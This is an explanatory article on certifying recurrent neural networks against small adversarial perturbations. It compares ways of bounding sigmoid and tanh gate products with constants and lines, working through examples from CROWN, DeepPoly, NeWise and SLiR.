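# Bounding sigmoid and tanh gates when certifying recurrent networks: planes, lines and constants compared

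## What is being certified, and why gates are the difficult part

A recurrent neural network processes a sequence one element at a time (the frames of a recording, the words of a sentence, the pen strokes of a handwritten digit) and carries a vector of numbers, the hidden state, from each time step to the next. Many such networks are classifiers, which compute a score for each class after the last element and output the class with the highest score. Like other neural networks, they are vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has changed too slightly for a person to notice but that the network misclassifies. Testing can find such inputs, but showing that none exist requires a proof.

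Robustness certification proves that a network still classifies a given input correctly when that input changes by up to a stated distance. A program called the verifier computes limits on every quantity inside the network over all such changes, and uses them to check that the right class keeps the highest score. Matrix multiplications and additions are fairly easy to bound, but nonlinear functions are harder. In the two most common gated designs, the LSTM (long short-term memory) and the GRU (gated recurrent unit), these functions appear as factors in products. Published methods differ largely in how they bound those products.

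### Perturbation balls and certificates

The original input is x₀, an altered input is x, and the perturbation is δ = x − x₀. The size of δ depends on the norm. The l1 norm is the sum of the absolute entries, |δ₁| + … + |δₙ|; the l2 norm is the Euclidean length; the l∞ norm is the largest absolute entry. The perturbation ball of radius ε contains every x with ‖x − x₀‖ₚ ≤ ε. *SoK*, a survey of certified robustness by Li, Xie and Li (2020), describes the two-dimensional ball as a diamond for l1, a circle for l2 and a square for l∞. Radii under different norms are not comparable. For example, the l∞ ball includes the corner where all n entries have moved by ε, which is at l2 distance ε√n and l1 distance nε from the centre.

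For a sequence, the certificate must also specify which frames can change and by how much. *POPQORN* (Ko, Lyu and colleagues, 2019), the first method with guarantees for LSTMs and GRUs, puts a separate ball of radius ε around each frame, so a sequence of m frames can move by up to m^(1/p)·ε in total. It also allows a single frame to move while the others stay fixed, which suits text, where an attacker may prefer to replace one word.

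Let F₁, F₂, … be the class scores and j the class of x₀. The verifier must prove that Fⱼ(x) − Fᵢ(x) > 0 for every x in the ball and every other class i. It cannot test infinitely many points, so it computes a lower bound Lⱼ on Fⱼ over the ball and an upper bound Uᵢ on each other score Fᵢ. If Lⱼ > Uᵢ for every other class i, the verifier has a certificate, a proof that no input within distance ε of x₀ changes the classification. Bounding the difference Fⱼ − Fᵢ directly is better, because Fⱼ may reach its minimum at a different input from the one where Fᵢ reaches its maximum.

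A failed check does not prove that an input is unsafe, because the bounds may be too loose. Lin and Hong (2026), in *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement*, give an illustrative case in which Lⱼ is 0.18 and the highest Uᵢ is 0.21, so there is no certificate. When they split one neuron's range in two and bound each half separately, the right class wins in both halves, which shows that the input was safe.

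Meng, Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, call a method sound if everything it proves is true, and complete if it can prove everything that is true. Verifiers built on bounds are sound but not complete, and their soundness depends on every bound they use. A bound is sound if it holds at every point of its interval or box. If the function crosses it at even one point, no certificate that depends on it is guaranteed. Tightness, how closely a bound follows the function, affects only how often the verifier succeeds. Because computer arithmetic rounds, a bound that is sound on paper can be slightly violated in code. Meng and colleagues found only a few papers that took this into account.

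### Finding the radius

The certified radius is the largest ε for which a method can give a certificate. It is a lower bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example, while any successful attack gives an upper bound. One cannot solve for the certified radius directly because the slopes and intercepts of the bounds change with ε, so Ko and colleagues use binary search. They start from some ε₀, compute the bounds and run the check, then lower ε after a failure or raise it after a success. They stop when the gap between the passing and failing values of ε is smaller than a set tolerance or the number of trials reaches a limit. The same search against a single rival class gives a targeted radius, and the smallest targeted radius over all rival classes is the radius for the input.

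Each trial repeats the whole bound computation, which is one reason the time needed to bound a single gate matters so much. The search also assumes that a method which certifies one radius would certify every smaller one. A network that is safe at one radius is safe at every smaller radius, but a method that gets its bounds from a numerical optimizer may certify one radius and fail to certify a smaller one. The search may then miss a larger radius that the method could certify, but it can't produce a false certificate, because every radius that passed the check has its own proof.

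### The equations, with their nonlinear terms

In a vanilla recurrent network, each step computes a pre-activation, the number that enters the activation function, and then applies that function:

yₜ = W·xₜ + R·hₜ₋₁ + b

hₜ = tanh(yₜ)

Here xₜ is the input at step t, hₜ is the hidden state, and W, R and b are weights fixed by training. The class scores are an affine function (a linear function plus a constant) of the last hidden state. The only nonlinear term is tanh, a function of one variable that rises from −1 to 1. When the sequence length is known, the loop can be unrolled into an ordinary loop-free network with one copy of the step per input, as Albarghouthi (2021) does in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*. Ko and colleagues accordingly call a time step a layer, so their "14-layer" network takes 14 frames.

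An LSTM adds a second vector, the cell state c, and regulates it with gates. A gate is a sigmoid, σ(y) = 1/(1 + e⁻ʸ), whose value lies between 0 and 1 and multiplies some other quantity. Four pre-activations, all affine, come first: yᶠ = Wᶠ·xₜ + Rᶠ·hₜ₋₁ + bᶠ for the forget gate, and yⁱ, yᵍ and yᵒ in the same form for the input gate, the candidate (or cell gate) and the output gate. Then, entry by entry,

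cₜ = σ(yᶠ)·cₜ₋₁ + σ(yⁱ)·tanh(yᵍ)

hₜ = σ(yᵒ)·tanh(cₜ)

A GRU has no separate cell state. Its reset gate yʳ and update gate yˢ have affine pre-activations like those above, and the rest of the step is

yⁿ = Wⁿ·xₜ + Rⁿ·(σ(yʳ)·hₜ₋₁) + bⁿ

hₜ = (1 − σ(yˢ))·tanh(yⁿ) + σ(yˢ)·hₜ₋₁

Software libraries differ slightly, for instance by applying the reset gate after multiplying by Rⁿ, but the kinds of term stay the same. Since 1 − σ(y) = σ(−y), every nonlinear term in either cell has one of two forms, σ(v)·z or σ(v)·tanh(z).

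| Cell | Nonlinear term | Form | v comes from | z comes from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | σ(yᶠ)·cₜ₋₁ | σ(v)·z | forget gate | previous cell state |
| LSTM | σ(yⁱ)·tanh(yᵍ) | σ(v)·tanh(z) | input gate | candidate |
| LSTM | σ(yᵒ)·tanh(cₜ) | σ(v)·tanh(z) | output gate | new cell state |
| GRU | σ(yʳ)·hₜ₋₁ | σ(v)·z | reset gate | previous hidden state |
| GRU | σ(yˢ)·hₜ₋₁ | σ(v)·z | update gate | previous hidden state |
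| GRU | (1 − σ(yˢ))·tanh(yⁿ) | σ(v)·tanh(z) | update gate, sign reversed | candidate |

These two-variable terms are the gate products, which Ko and colleagues call cross-nonlinearity. Every sigmoid and tanh in both cells is part of a gate product. An LSTM with 32 hidden units and 14 frames, one of the sizes Ko and colleagues tested, has up to 3 × 32 × 14 = 1,344 gate products, and each needs an upper and a lower bound.

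Multiplying a linear bound on the sigmoid by a linear bound on the tanh gives a quadratic function, so the verifier still has a nonlinear function to bound. The surface σ(v)·z is a saddle at every point (the determinant of its second derivatives is −σ′(v)², which is always negative), so each tangent plane passes above it in some directions and below it in others. A tangent plane is therefore not a sound bound here, although any tangent plane is a sound lower bound for a convex function and a sound upper bound for a concave one. Ryou, Chen and colleagues (2020) state in *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* that the best planes for gate products have no closed-form solution, unlike the best lines for a single sigmoid or tanh. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tighter Truncated Rectangular Prism Approximation for RNN Robustness Verification*, still identify the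 same two terms as the key challenge in bounding an LSTM.

### Why exact analysis is out of reach

Exact certification is hard even without gates. For networks that use the ReLU function, max(0, x), the problem is NP-complete, and the exact methods that Li and colleagues survey take time exponential in the number of neurons in the worst case. They add that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a fixed fraction of the radius an exact method would certify.

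Sigmoid and tanh add a deeper problem because they involve the exponential function. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (Isac, Zohar and colleagues, 2023) considers feedforward networks that may combine ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and a logarithmic variant of ReLU. It proves that an algorithm that always settles the verification question for these networks exists if and only if there is an algorithm that decides every statement about the real numbers with addition, multiplication, order and the exponential. Alfred Tarski asked in the 1950s whether the second algorithm exists, and the question is still open. *Verisig* (2018), a verifier for control systems that contain neural networks, had already linked the sigmoid case to Schanuel's conjecture, an unproved statement in number theory. The problem is decidable if answers only need to be correct within a small error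 tolerance, but Isac and colleagues classify this version as NP-complete.

Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, proved that verification with a tolerance remains NP-complete even for sigmoid and tanh networks only six neurons wide, and also when the same network is applied repeatedly for a bounded number of steps. For ReLU networks of width four, they showed how verification gets harder as the bound on the number of steps loosens, and becomes undecidable when there is no bound. They take this to mean that the computation needed for certification grows with depth or the number of steps rather than with width, which is a problem for long sequences. Calculating how much of an input region is unsafe is also hard. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that computing this share exactly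 is #P-hard, even for a single time step (#P is a class of counting problems at least as hard as NP).

These are all worst-case results, and the hard instances are artificial. Bournez and colleagues, for example, build theirs to simulate Turing machines. Trained networks may well be easier to certify. But the exact approach to recurrent networks that Ryou and colleagues review, which encodes the network as an optimization problem with integer variables, handles only ReLU and does not cover LSTMs.

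### Intervals, and what linear functions add

Interval arithmetic, the simplest replacement for exact analysis, keeps a lower and an upper limit for each number and combines the limits by fixed rules. The lower limit of a sum is the sum of the lower limits, and the same holds for upper limits. Multiplying an interval by a negative factor swaps its limits. An increasing function such as σ or tanh maps [l, u] to [σ(l), σ(u)] or [tanh(l), tanh(u)], and the product of two intervals runs from the smallest to the largest of the four products of their endpoints. Each rule is sound and takes very little computation. When a quantity enters an activation function, its limits [l, u] are called its pre-activation interval.

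Interval arithmetic discards the connection between quantities that depend on the same input. Ryou and colleagues introduce their method with a single LSTM cell that has one input x between −1.2 and 1.2, two units and no earlier cell state. Every gate of the first unit has pre-activation x, and every gate of the second has 0.5x + 1. The task is to prove that the second output always exceeds the first. Evaluating the formulas shows that it does, by at least about 0.10. Interval arithmetic on the same cell gives at most 0.43 for the first output and at least 0.13 for the second, so it guarantees only that the difference is at least −0.30, which does not prove the claim. The outputs do reach 0.43 and 0.13, but at x = 1.2 and x = −1.2 respectively, so no single input produces both values.

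A linear relaxation of a nonlinear function is a pair of linear functions, one never above it and one never below it on a given interval or box. A linear function of linear functions is again linear, so the verifier can chain relaxations through any number of steps and bound the scores by linear functions of the input x. The maximum of a linear function w·x over the lₚ ball of radius ε around x₀ also has a closed form, w·x₀ + ε‖w‖_q with 1/p + 1/q = 1. For the l∞ ball, q is 1, and the maximum is reached when every entry moves by the full ε in its worst direction, which adds |wᵢ|·ε for each entry.

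For a gate product g(v, z), which stands for either form, with v and z confined to a box, the literature offers three kinds of bound. Constant bounds are two numbers between which the product stays:

c₁ ≤ g(v, z) ≤ c₂

Bounding lines vary with one of the two variables, here v:

a₁v + c₁ ≤ g(v, z) ≤ a₂v + c₂

Bounding planes vary with both:

a₁v + b₁z + c₁ ≤ g(v, z) ≤ a₂v + b₂z + c₂

Constant bounds always exist, as Ko and colleagues point out, because a continuous function on a closed box has a maximum and a minimum. A constant is a line of slope zero, and a line is a plane with one slope set to zero. So on a given box, the best pair of planes is at least as tight as the best pair of lines, which is at least as tight as the best pair of constants. Planes are harder to construct, though, because each must stay entirely above or entirely below a saddle-shaped surface over a whole rectangle.

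### Which comes first

All three kinds of bound depend on the box, which is the pair of intervals containing v and z. A plane that is sound for v between −1 and 1 may cut through the surface at v = 1.5, so the verifier needs both intervals before it can relax the product. From the second time step on, however, those intervals depend on earlier gate products, which the verifier has only as relaxations.

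The verifier solves this by working forward in time. At the first step, the previous states are fixed numbers and the pre-activations are affine in the input, so the closed form above gives the exact pre-activation intervals. The verifier relaxes the forget and input products over these intervals, which gives an interval for the new cell state. The output product has the cell state as its second variable, so the verifier needs this interval to complete the box for that product. Relaxing the output product gives bounds on the hidden state, which give the pre-activation intervals for the second step, and the process repeats. Most verifiers tighten each interval by backward substitution, which replaces every quantity in a linear bound with its own linear bound until only the input is left.

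Looseness spreads along the same path, because a wide interval makes a large box, which forces a loose relaxation, which widens the intervals of the next step. In the example with scores 0.18 and 0.21, two neurons have intervals that straddle zero, one at each of two time steps. Lin and Hong count the earlier one as more harmful and split it.

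## Bounding one sigmoid or tanh between two lines

Certifying a vanilla recurrent network requires only lines around each tanh. Some methods also use separate lines around the sigmoid and the tanh to bound gate products.

Both functions have the same S shape. They are convex to the left of zero, where the slope grows from left to right, and concave to the right of zero, where the slope shrinks. Zero is the inflection point, where the slope reaches its maximum of 1/4 for the sigmoid and 1 for tanh. Given a pre-activation interval [l, u], a verifier can use two kinds of line. The chord joins the points of the curve at l and u. A tangent touches the curve at one point and has the same slope as the curve there.

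The running example is tanh on [−1, 2], where the curve rises from −0.762 to 0.964. Its slope is 0.420 at the left end and 0.071 at the right end, and the chord has slope 0.575.

### Three positions of the interval

*Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced CROWN, which bounds each activation function by two lines chosen according to where the interval lies.

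If u ≤ 0, the curve is convex on the whole interval, so it never rises above its chord or falls below any of its tangents. The chord is therefore a sound upper line, and the tangent at any point d between l and u is a sound lower line. If l ≥ 0, the curve is concave, so the chord is the lower line and the tangent is the upper line. On [0, 2], for instance, the chord 0.482x lies below tanh, and the tangent at 1, 0.420x + 0.342, lies above it.

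An interval that straddles zero is harder. On [−1, 2] the chord runs above tanh at −0.9 and below it at 0, so it is neither an upper nor a lower bound. CROWN instead draws the upper line from the left endpoint of the curve so that it touches the curve again at some d ≥ 0. The line from (l, f(l)) to (d, f(d)) must have the same slope as the curve at d:

(f(d) − f(l)) / (d − l) = f′(d)

Here f is the sigmoid or tanh and f′ is its slope, which is σ(x)(1 − σ(x)) for the sigmoid and 1 − tanh²(x) for tanh. For tanh on [−1, 2], the solution is d = 0.458 and the upper line is 0.816x + 0.055. If the tangent point d is at or beyond the interval's upper end u, CROWN uses the chord. This happens exactly when the curve's slope at u is at least the chord's slope, so a program can check for it before solving for d.

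The proof that this line is sound treats the two sides of 0 separately. From 0 to u the curve is concave, so it lies below its tangent at d. From l to 0 the curve is convex, so it lies below the straight segment from (l, f(l)) to (0, f(0)). The upper line meets that segment at l and is at least as high at 0, so it lies above the segment and hence above the curve. When the chord replaces the tangent, the argument from l to 0 is unchanged. Between 0 and u, the curve's slope is never less than its slope at u, which is at least the chord's. Going left from u, the curve therefore drops at least as fast as the chord, so it stays below the chord.

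The lower line is the mirror image of the upper one. It starts at the right endpoint and touches the curve at some d ≤ 0. For tanh on [−1, 2], it touches at −0.770, and the line is 0.582x − 0.199. The code for the upper line can also compute the lower one, because tanh(x) = −tanh(−x) and σ(x) = 1 − σ(−x). If ax + b is a sound upper line on [−u, −l], then on [l, u] a sound lower line is ax − b for tanh and ax + 1 − b for the sigmoid.

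### Bisection, and the side on which to stop

The equation for d has no convenient closed-form solution, so the program searches for it. Let

F(d) = f(d) − f(l) − (d − l)·f′(d)

For an interval that straddles zero, F is negative at d = 0. Its derivative is −(d − l)·f″(d), which is positive for d > 0 because the curve is concave there. F therefore increases from 0 to u and crosses zero at most once. Bisection starts with the bracket [0, u], evaluates F at the midpoint, keeps the half in which F changes sign, and repeats.

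In the running example, F(1) = 0.683, F(0.5) = 0.044, F(0.25) = −0.169 and F(0.375) = −0.078. These four evaluations narrow the bracket from [0, 2] to [0.375, 0.5]. Thirty evaluations would reduce its width to about two billionths.

However long it runs, bisection returns a bracket rather than the exact root, and one end of the bracket gives an unsound line. Which end that is depends on how the program draws the line. If it draws the tangent to the curve at the point it found, it must use the right end. The tangent at 0.5 passes above the left endpoint of the curve and is sound. The tangent at 0.375 reaches −0.840 at x = −1, where tanh is −0.762, so it lies 0.078 below the function there.

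CROWN's formulas take the slope from the point d but fix the line at the left endpoint (l, f(l)), which reverses the safe side. A line from the left endpoint with the slope at 0.375 is steeper than necessary but sound. With the slope at 0.5, the line is too shallow and lies 0.044 below tanh at x = 0.5. The program must therefore use the left end of the bisection interval. A third construction, the straight line through the left endpoint and the approximate contact point, is slightly unsound with either end because it cuts the curve instead of touching it. After thirty halvings these errors are tiny, but they still make the bound unsound. Using the safe end takes no extra computation, and shifting the intercept slightly outward covers the remaining rounding error.

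### Why the midpoint decides the area

Zhang, Weng and colleagues allow any tangent point in the convex and concave cases. Most verifiers choose lines that minimize the area between the upper and lower bounds over [l, u], according to *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions* (Kern, Antal and colleagues, 2026). Dividing that area by the width of the interval gives the mean gap, the average vertical distance between the two bounds.

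For straight lines, minimizing the area reduces to a question about one point. The area under a line ax + b between l and u is

(u − l) · (a·(l + u)/2 + b)

which is the width of the interval times the height of the line at its midpoint. The width is fixed, so the best upper line is the sound one that is lowest at the midpoint, and the best lower line is the sound one that is highest there. The mean gap is the distance between the two lines at that point.

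In the concave part, the best upper line is therefore the tangent at the midpoint, since it touches the curve there and no sound upper line can be lower. For a straddling interval, the program compares the midpoint with d, the contact point of the line drawn from the left endpoint. If the midpoint lies to the right of d, the tangent at the midpoint is sound and optimal; otherwise, the line from the left endpoint is optimal. On [−1, 2] the midpoint is 0.5 and d is 0.458, so the best upper line is the tangent at 0.5, which is 0.786x + 0.069. For the lower line, the contact point is −0.770, which is to the left of the midpoint, so the line drawn from the right endpoint is optimal. The mean gap between the two lines is 0.462 − 0.092 = 0.37.

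CROWN's two endpoint lines have a mean gap of 0.3711 here, compared with 0.3704 for the best pair. The difference can be larger when the midpoint lies well inside the concave part.

### Cheaper lines and parallel lines

Some rules need no search. *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019) described the verifier DeepPoly, which takes the smaller of the curve's slopes at l and u. When the interval straddles zero, DeepPoly draws a line with this slope through the left endpoint as the lower bound and another through the right endpoint as the upper bound. The slope of an S-shaped function is smallest at one end of the interval, so the curve rises at least as fast as either line, and both bounds are sound. When the whole interval lies on one side of zero, DeepPoly uses the chord as the upper or lower bound, whichever is sound.

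DeepPoly's relaxation is loose on wide intervals. The slope of tanh at 2 is only 0.071, so the lines on [−1, 2] are almost flat and their mean gap is 1.51, compared with 1.73 for the two constants −0.762 and 0.964. Usefully, DeepPoly's lines never leave the function's true output range [f(l), f(u)]. CROWN's upper line reaches 1.687 at x = 2, although tanh never exceeds 1.

Verifiers that represent sets of values as zonotopes need the upper and lower lines to be parallel. This need not make the bounds much looser. On [−1, 2], the best parallel pair has slope 0.582 and a mean gap of 0.40, and a pair with the chord's slope has a mean gap of 0.41. DeepPoly's two lines are also parallel, so they are loose because of their slope, not because they are parallel.

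Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Tightest Linear Approximation for Robustness Verification of Sigmoid-like Neural Networks*, proposed a rule between these extremes in their tool NeWise. It compares the chord's slope k with the slopes at the two ends:

- If f′(l) < k < f′(u), the upper line is the chord and the lower line is the tangent at l.
- If f′(u) < k < f′(l), the upper line is the tangent at u and the lower line is the chord.
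- If k is greater than both, the upper line is the tangent at u and the lower line is the tangent at l.

The running example falls under the third rule. DeepPoly uses the smaller slope for both lines, while NeWise gives each line the curve's slope at that line's own endpoint. The upper line is the same as DeepPoly's, but the lower line has slope 0.420, and the mean gap drops to 0.99.

| Rule for tanh on [−1, 2] | Upper bound | Lower bound | Mean gap |
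|---|---|---|---|
| Constants | 0.964 | −0.762 | 1.73 |
| DeepPoly | 0.071x + 0.823 | 0.071x − 0.691 | 1.51 |
| NeWise | 0.071x + 0.823 | 0.420x − 0.342 | 0.99 |
| Best parallel lines | 0.582x + 0.199 | 0.582x − 0.199 | 0.40 |
| CROWN | 0.816x + 0.055 | 0.582x − 0.199 | 0.37 |
| Best separate lines | 0.786x + 0.069 | 0.582x − 0.199 | 0.37 |

The coefficients in the table are rounded, so some of the lines as printed cross tanh very slightly.

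### When the smaller gap proves less

NeWise's lines have a far larger mean gap than CROWN's, but NeWise's designers call them "provably tightest" under a different measure of tightness. A small network in the same paper shows why the difference matters.

The network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1, and two sigmoid neurons. The verifier has to prove that

7σ(x₁ − x₂) − σ(x₁ + x₂) > 0

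This is true because the expression rises with x₁ and falls with x₂ everywhere in the square, so its minimum is 0.334, at x₁ = −1, x₂ = 1. Both sigmoids have the pre-activation interval [−2, 2]. The lines of least area, which have slope 0.204, give a lower bound of −0.079, so the proof fails. Tangents at the endpoints have a mean gap about six times as large, but Zhang, Wu and colleagues report that they give a lower bound of 0.177, so the proof succeeds.

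The result follows from the worst input, which puts the first sigmoid at −2, the left end of its interval. Any error in that sigmoid's bound is multiplied by its weight of 7. The endpoint tangent touches the curve at −2, while the least-area line is 0.055 too low, which becomes an error of 0.39 after multiplication. The second sigmoid is at 0, where the endpoint tangent is 0.17 too low and the least-area line 0.03, but this difference matters much less because the weight is 1. A certificate depends on the bounds at the worst input, not on the mean gap over the whole interval. Under the l∞ norm, the worst input is a corner of the ball, which often pushes neurons towards the ends of their intervals.

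The published figure of 0.177 also shows the danger of rounding. The paper gives the slope of the endpoint tangents as 0.104, but it is 0.10499. With the truncated slope, the lower line lies about 0.002 above the sigmoid at −2, so it is no longer a sound bound. Exact coefficients give a lower bound of 0.164, which still proves the property.

The best choice for this network mixes the two rules, with a least-area line above the second sigmoid and an endpoint tangent below the first. It gives 0.307, close to the true minimum. Zhang, Wu and colleagues find this combination by gradient descent. They call a relaxation network-wise tightest if no other choice of lines gives a higher minimum for the lower bound of any output, or a lower maximum for its upper bound. For a network with one hidden layer, they describe the problem of finding this relaxation as efficiently solvable, because the pre-activation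 intervals don't depend on the lines. With more layers, the lines in one layer change the intervals in the next, and the problem becomes non-convex, so a search can get stuck at a choice that is only locally best.

For deeper networks they therefore fall back on the three slope rules. Their neuron-wise criterion requires the upper line to equal the function at u and the lower line to equal it at l, so that the relaxation does not extend the neuron's output range. Among the lines that satisfy this, they choose those that enclose the least area. They prove that the resulting lines are network-wise tightest if each input enters all first-layer neurons with weights of the same sign and all later weights are non-negative.

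Under these conditions, every neuron reaches its maximum at the same corner of the input region and its minimum at the opposite corner. Both lines and constants are exact at these corners. If the negative weights in the example are made positive, the output ranges over [1.430, 10.570], and plain interval arithmetic gives the same result. The theorem's strongest guarantee therefore applies where constants already give exact bounds and the choice of lines matters little. Trained recurrent networks normally have weights of both signs in every gate, so the theorem rarely applies to them.

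The experiments are more encouraging for the rule than this suggests. On a five-layer MNIST network (handwritten digits) with non-negative weights, NeWise's average certified radius was 0.0091, against 0.0071 for both VeriNet and DeepCert. VeriNet minimizes area, while DeepCert uses a tangent parallel to the chord when the interval is mostly on one side of zero. Zhang, Wu and colleagues also compared VeriNet and DeepCert on 20 ordinary sigmoid networks, with 100 images each. VeriNet had the larger average radius on 13 and DeepCert on seven, and the difference never exceeded about 3 percent. All of these networks were feedforward, so the results don't show how the rules rank inside an LSTM.

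*Supplementary Materials for Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* considers a method that carries linear bounds forward one layer at a time. It proves that if the slopes are non-negative, lowering an upper line or raising a lower line at either end of its interval never loosens the bounds on the next layer. A line that is better at both ends is therefore always worth choosing. Area is useful only for choosing between lines that cross, as the two lower lines in the example do.

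### Flat stretches

Sigmoid and tanh saturate far from zero, meaning they become nearly flat. On [3, 4] tanh rises only from 0.9951 to 0.9993, so constant upper and lower bounds have a mean gap of 0.004. The best lines reduce the gap to 0.001, an improvement too small to matter for most certificates. If a trained gate stays almost fully open or closed over the whole perturbation ball, a verifier can bound its sigmoid with constants and skip the search for the best lines.

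This works only if the whole interval lies on one plateau. On [−10, 10], tanh is flat at both ends but rises by 2 in between. Constants have a mean gap of 2 there, and the best lines, drawn from the endpoints with slope 0.166, have a mean gap of 1.31. DeepPoly's and NeWise's rules both use the slope of tanh at the ends of the interval, which is practically zero here, so neither does noticeably better than constants.

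Small slopes also cause numerical trouble. CROWN writes a line as α(x + β), where α is the slope, so a tangent at d has β = f(d)/α − d, which requires dividing by a number close to zero when α is small. Zhang, Weng and colleagues recommend computing the intercept directly as f(d) − α·d. The chord's slope can also be inaccurate when l and u almost coincide, because it is the quotient of two very small differences. Constants are a safe substitute on such a narrow interval, since the function can hardly change across it.

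### Choosing the slope first

All the rules so far choose a contact point and derive the slope from it. Kern and colleagues reverse the order in SLiR (Shifting-based Linear Relaxations). They fix any slope m and shift the line mx upward until it clears the function. The required shift is

b(m) = max of f(x) − m·x over [l, u]

and mx + b(m) is a sound upper line for every m. The minimum in place of the maximum gives a sound lower line. The program does not need to search the interval for the maximum. It can only occur at l, at u, or at a point where the curve has slope m, and for sigmoid and tanh these points have formulas:

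tanh: x = ±artanh(√(1 − m)), for 0 < m ≤ 1

sigmoid: x = ln(s/(1 − s)) with s = 1/2 ± √(1/4 − m), for 0 < m ≤ 1/4

For slopes outside these ranges, checking the two endpoints is enough. In the running example, m = 0.5 gives the points ±0.881. The largest value of tanh(x) − 0.5x among the four candidates is 0.266 and the smallest is −0.266, so 0.5x + 0.266 is a sound upper bound and 0.5x − 0.266 is a sound lower bound.

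The paper's tanh formula is correct in the appendix but misprinted in the main text, which has arctan, the inverse of tan, where the derivation has the inverse of tanh. A program using arctan would evaluate the wrong points, find a shift of 0.240 instead of 0.266, and produce an upper line that crosses tanh.

Other activation functions have no such formula for the points of slope m. For these, Kern and colleagues approximate the function with a chain of straight segments. They then shift each segment up or down until it clears the function, using a known limit on the function's steepness (a Lipschitz constant) to prove that the shift is sufficient. The maximum of f(x) − m·x is then easy to bound, because on a straight segment it can only occur at an end. They build the shifted segments once and reuse them for every slope. Their code for all the one-variable activations that α-CROWN also supports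 takes 154 lines of code, compared with 1,340 in α-CROWN, a successor of CROWN with adjustable bounding lines.

Every slope gives a sound line, but many give a looser bound than necessary. On [−1, 2], for example, the slope m = 0.9 gives the upper line 0.9x + 0.138, which touches tanh only at the left endpoint and lies above CROWN's line, 0.816x + 0.055, everywhere else. Kern and colleagues prove that the useful slopes are those of the convex hull, the smallest convex region that contains the graph. In this example, they range from 0.071 to 0.816 for upper lines and from 0.420 to 0.582 for lower lines. Within these limits, Kern and colleagues start with the slopes that minimize the area, then use an optimizer to adjust them to the property being proved.

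## Bounding a gate product cheaply: constants and lines in one variable

A gate product multiplies σ(v), the sigmoid of one variable, by a factor T(z) that can be positive or negative. T(z) is z in one form of the product and tanh(z) in the other. In the box, v lies between v₋ and v₊, and z lies between z₋ and z₊. Constant bounds need only the values of σ and T at the ends of these intervals. Bounding lines also need the one-variable methods for S-shaped curves.

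The product is σ(v)·tanh(z) unless stated otherwise. The examples use two boxes, both with v in [−1, 1]. Box A has z in [−1, 1], so the second factor changes sign. Box B has z in [0.5, 1.5], so the second factor stays positive.

### The range from the corners

The tightest constants are the largest and smallest values of the product on the box, and both lie at corners. For fixed v, the product rises with z because σ(v) is positive and T is increasing, so its largest value lies on the edge z = z₊ and its smallest on the edge z = z₋. On each edge T(z) is fixed, so the product rises with v if T(z) is positive and falls if it is negative, which puts its largest and smallest values at the ends of the edge.

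| Position of z | Largest value | Smallest value |
|---|---|---|
| z₋ ≥ 0 | σ(v₊)·T(z₊) | σ(v₋)·T(z₋) |
| z₋ < 0 < z₊ | σ(v₊)·T(z₊) | σ(v₊)·T(z₋) |
| z₊ ≤ 0 | σ(v₋)·T(z₊) | σ(v₊)·T(z₋) |

On box A the range is [−0.557, 0.557], so the constants have a mean gap of 1.11. On box B the range is [0.124, 0.662], with a mean gap of 0.54.

The product has its minimum at the lower end of both ranges only when z₋ ≥ 0. A common mistake is to assume this always holds because both factors are increasing. On box A, that assumption gives a lower bound of σ(−1)·tanh(−1) = −0.205, which is unsound because the true minimum is −0.557, at v = 1 and z = −1. Tests that use only boxes with positive z would never reveal the error. The safest code computes all four corner products and takes their maximum and minimum. This requires two more multiplications than the table but no sign tests.

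Interval arithmetic uses the same four-corner rule, so it bounds a single product exactly on the box. In *Cert-RNN*, Du, Ji and colleagues still reject it for gate products because it loses the relation between the two factors.

A verifier that relies on finer bounds can still use the corner rule as a quick check. In the small LSTM cell that Ryou and colleagues use as an example, the gate and candidate pre-activations of the second unit both lie in [0.4, 1.6]. The corner rule puts the unit's cell state in [0.23, 0.77]. The paper gives the interval as [−0.79, 0.62], which cannot be right, since the cell state reaches 0.77 at x = 1.2. When two methods both give sound intervals, the verifier can intersect them. Sloped bounds can go outside the true range near the ends of a box, so this sometimes tightens the result with almost no extra computation.

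### Keeping the gate variable

A line in v must lie above the product for every z in the box. This is the same as lying above the product's largest value over z, which is a function of v alone. For each v, the product is largest at z₊ and smallest at z₋, so

T(z₋)·σ(v) ≤ σ(v)·T(z) ≤ T(z₊)·σ(v)

The two outer curves are sigmoids multiplied by fixed numbers, so the verifier needs one sound upper line and one sound lower line for σ on [v₋, v₊], which it multiplies by T(z₊) and T(z₋). If T(z₋) is negative, the lower bound for the product comes from the sigmoid's upper line, because multiplying by a negative number turns an upper line into a lower one.

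On [−1, 1] the best lines for the sigmoid are 0.236v + 0.505 and 0.236v + 0.495. Box A has T(z₊) = 0.762 and T(z₋) = −0.762, so both of its bounds use the upper line:

−0.179v − 0.384 ≤ σ(v)·tanh(z) ≤ 0.179v + 0.384

The lines slope in opposite directions, so the gap between them grows from 0.41 at v = −1, where the gate is nearly closed and the product stays small, to 1.13 at v = 1.

On box B both multipliers are positive. The upper line is 0.905 times the sigmoid's upper line, which gives 0.213v + 0.457. The lower line is 0.462 times the sigmoid's lower line, which gives 0.109v + 0.229.

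Lin and colleagues show that the volume between two bounding planes over a box is the area of the box times the distance between the planes at its centre. The rule also covers lines in one variable, so their mean gap equals the gap at the centre, which is 0.77 on box A and 0.23 on box B.

### Keeping the other variable, and the kink at zero

Discarding v is less simple, because T(z) can change sign. For fixed z the product is largest at v₊ if T(z) is positive and at v₋ if it is negative. The upper curve is therefore

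σ(v₋)·T(z) for z < 0, and σ(v₊)·T(z) for z ≥ 0

and the lower curve swaps the two factors:

σ(v₊)·T(z) for z < 0, and σ(v₋)·T(z) for z ≥ 0

Each curve is a single scaled copy of T if z keeps one sign on the box, and has a kink at zero if z changes sign. On box A, the upper curve's slope jumps from 0.269 to 0.731 at the kink, and the lower curve's slope drops from 0.731 to 0.269. Discarding z never produces a kink, because σ(v) is always positive.

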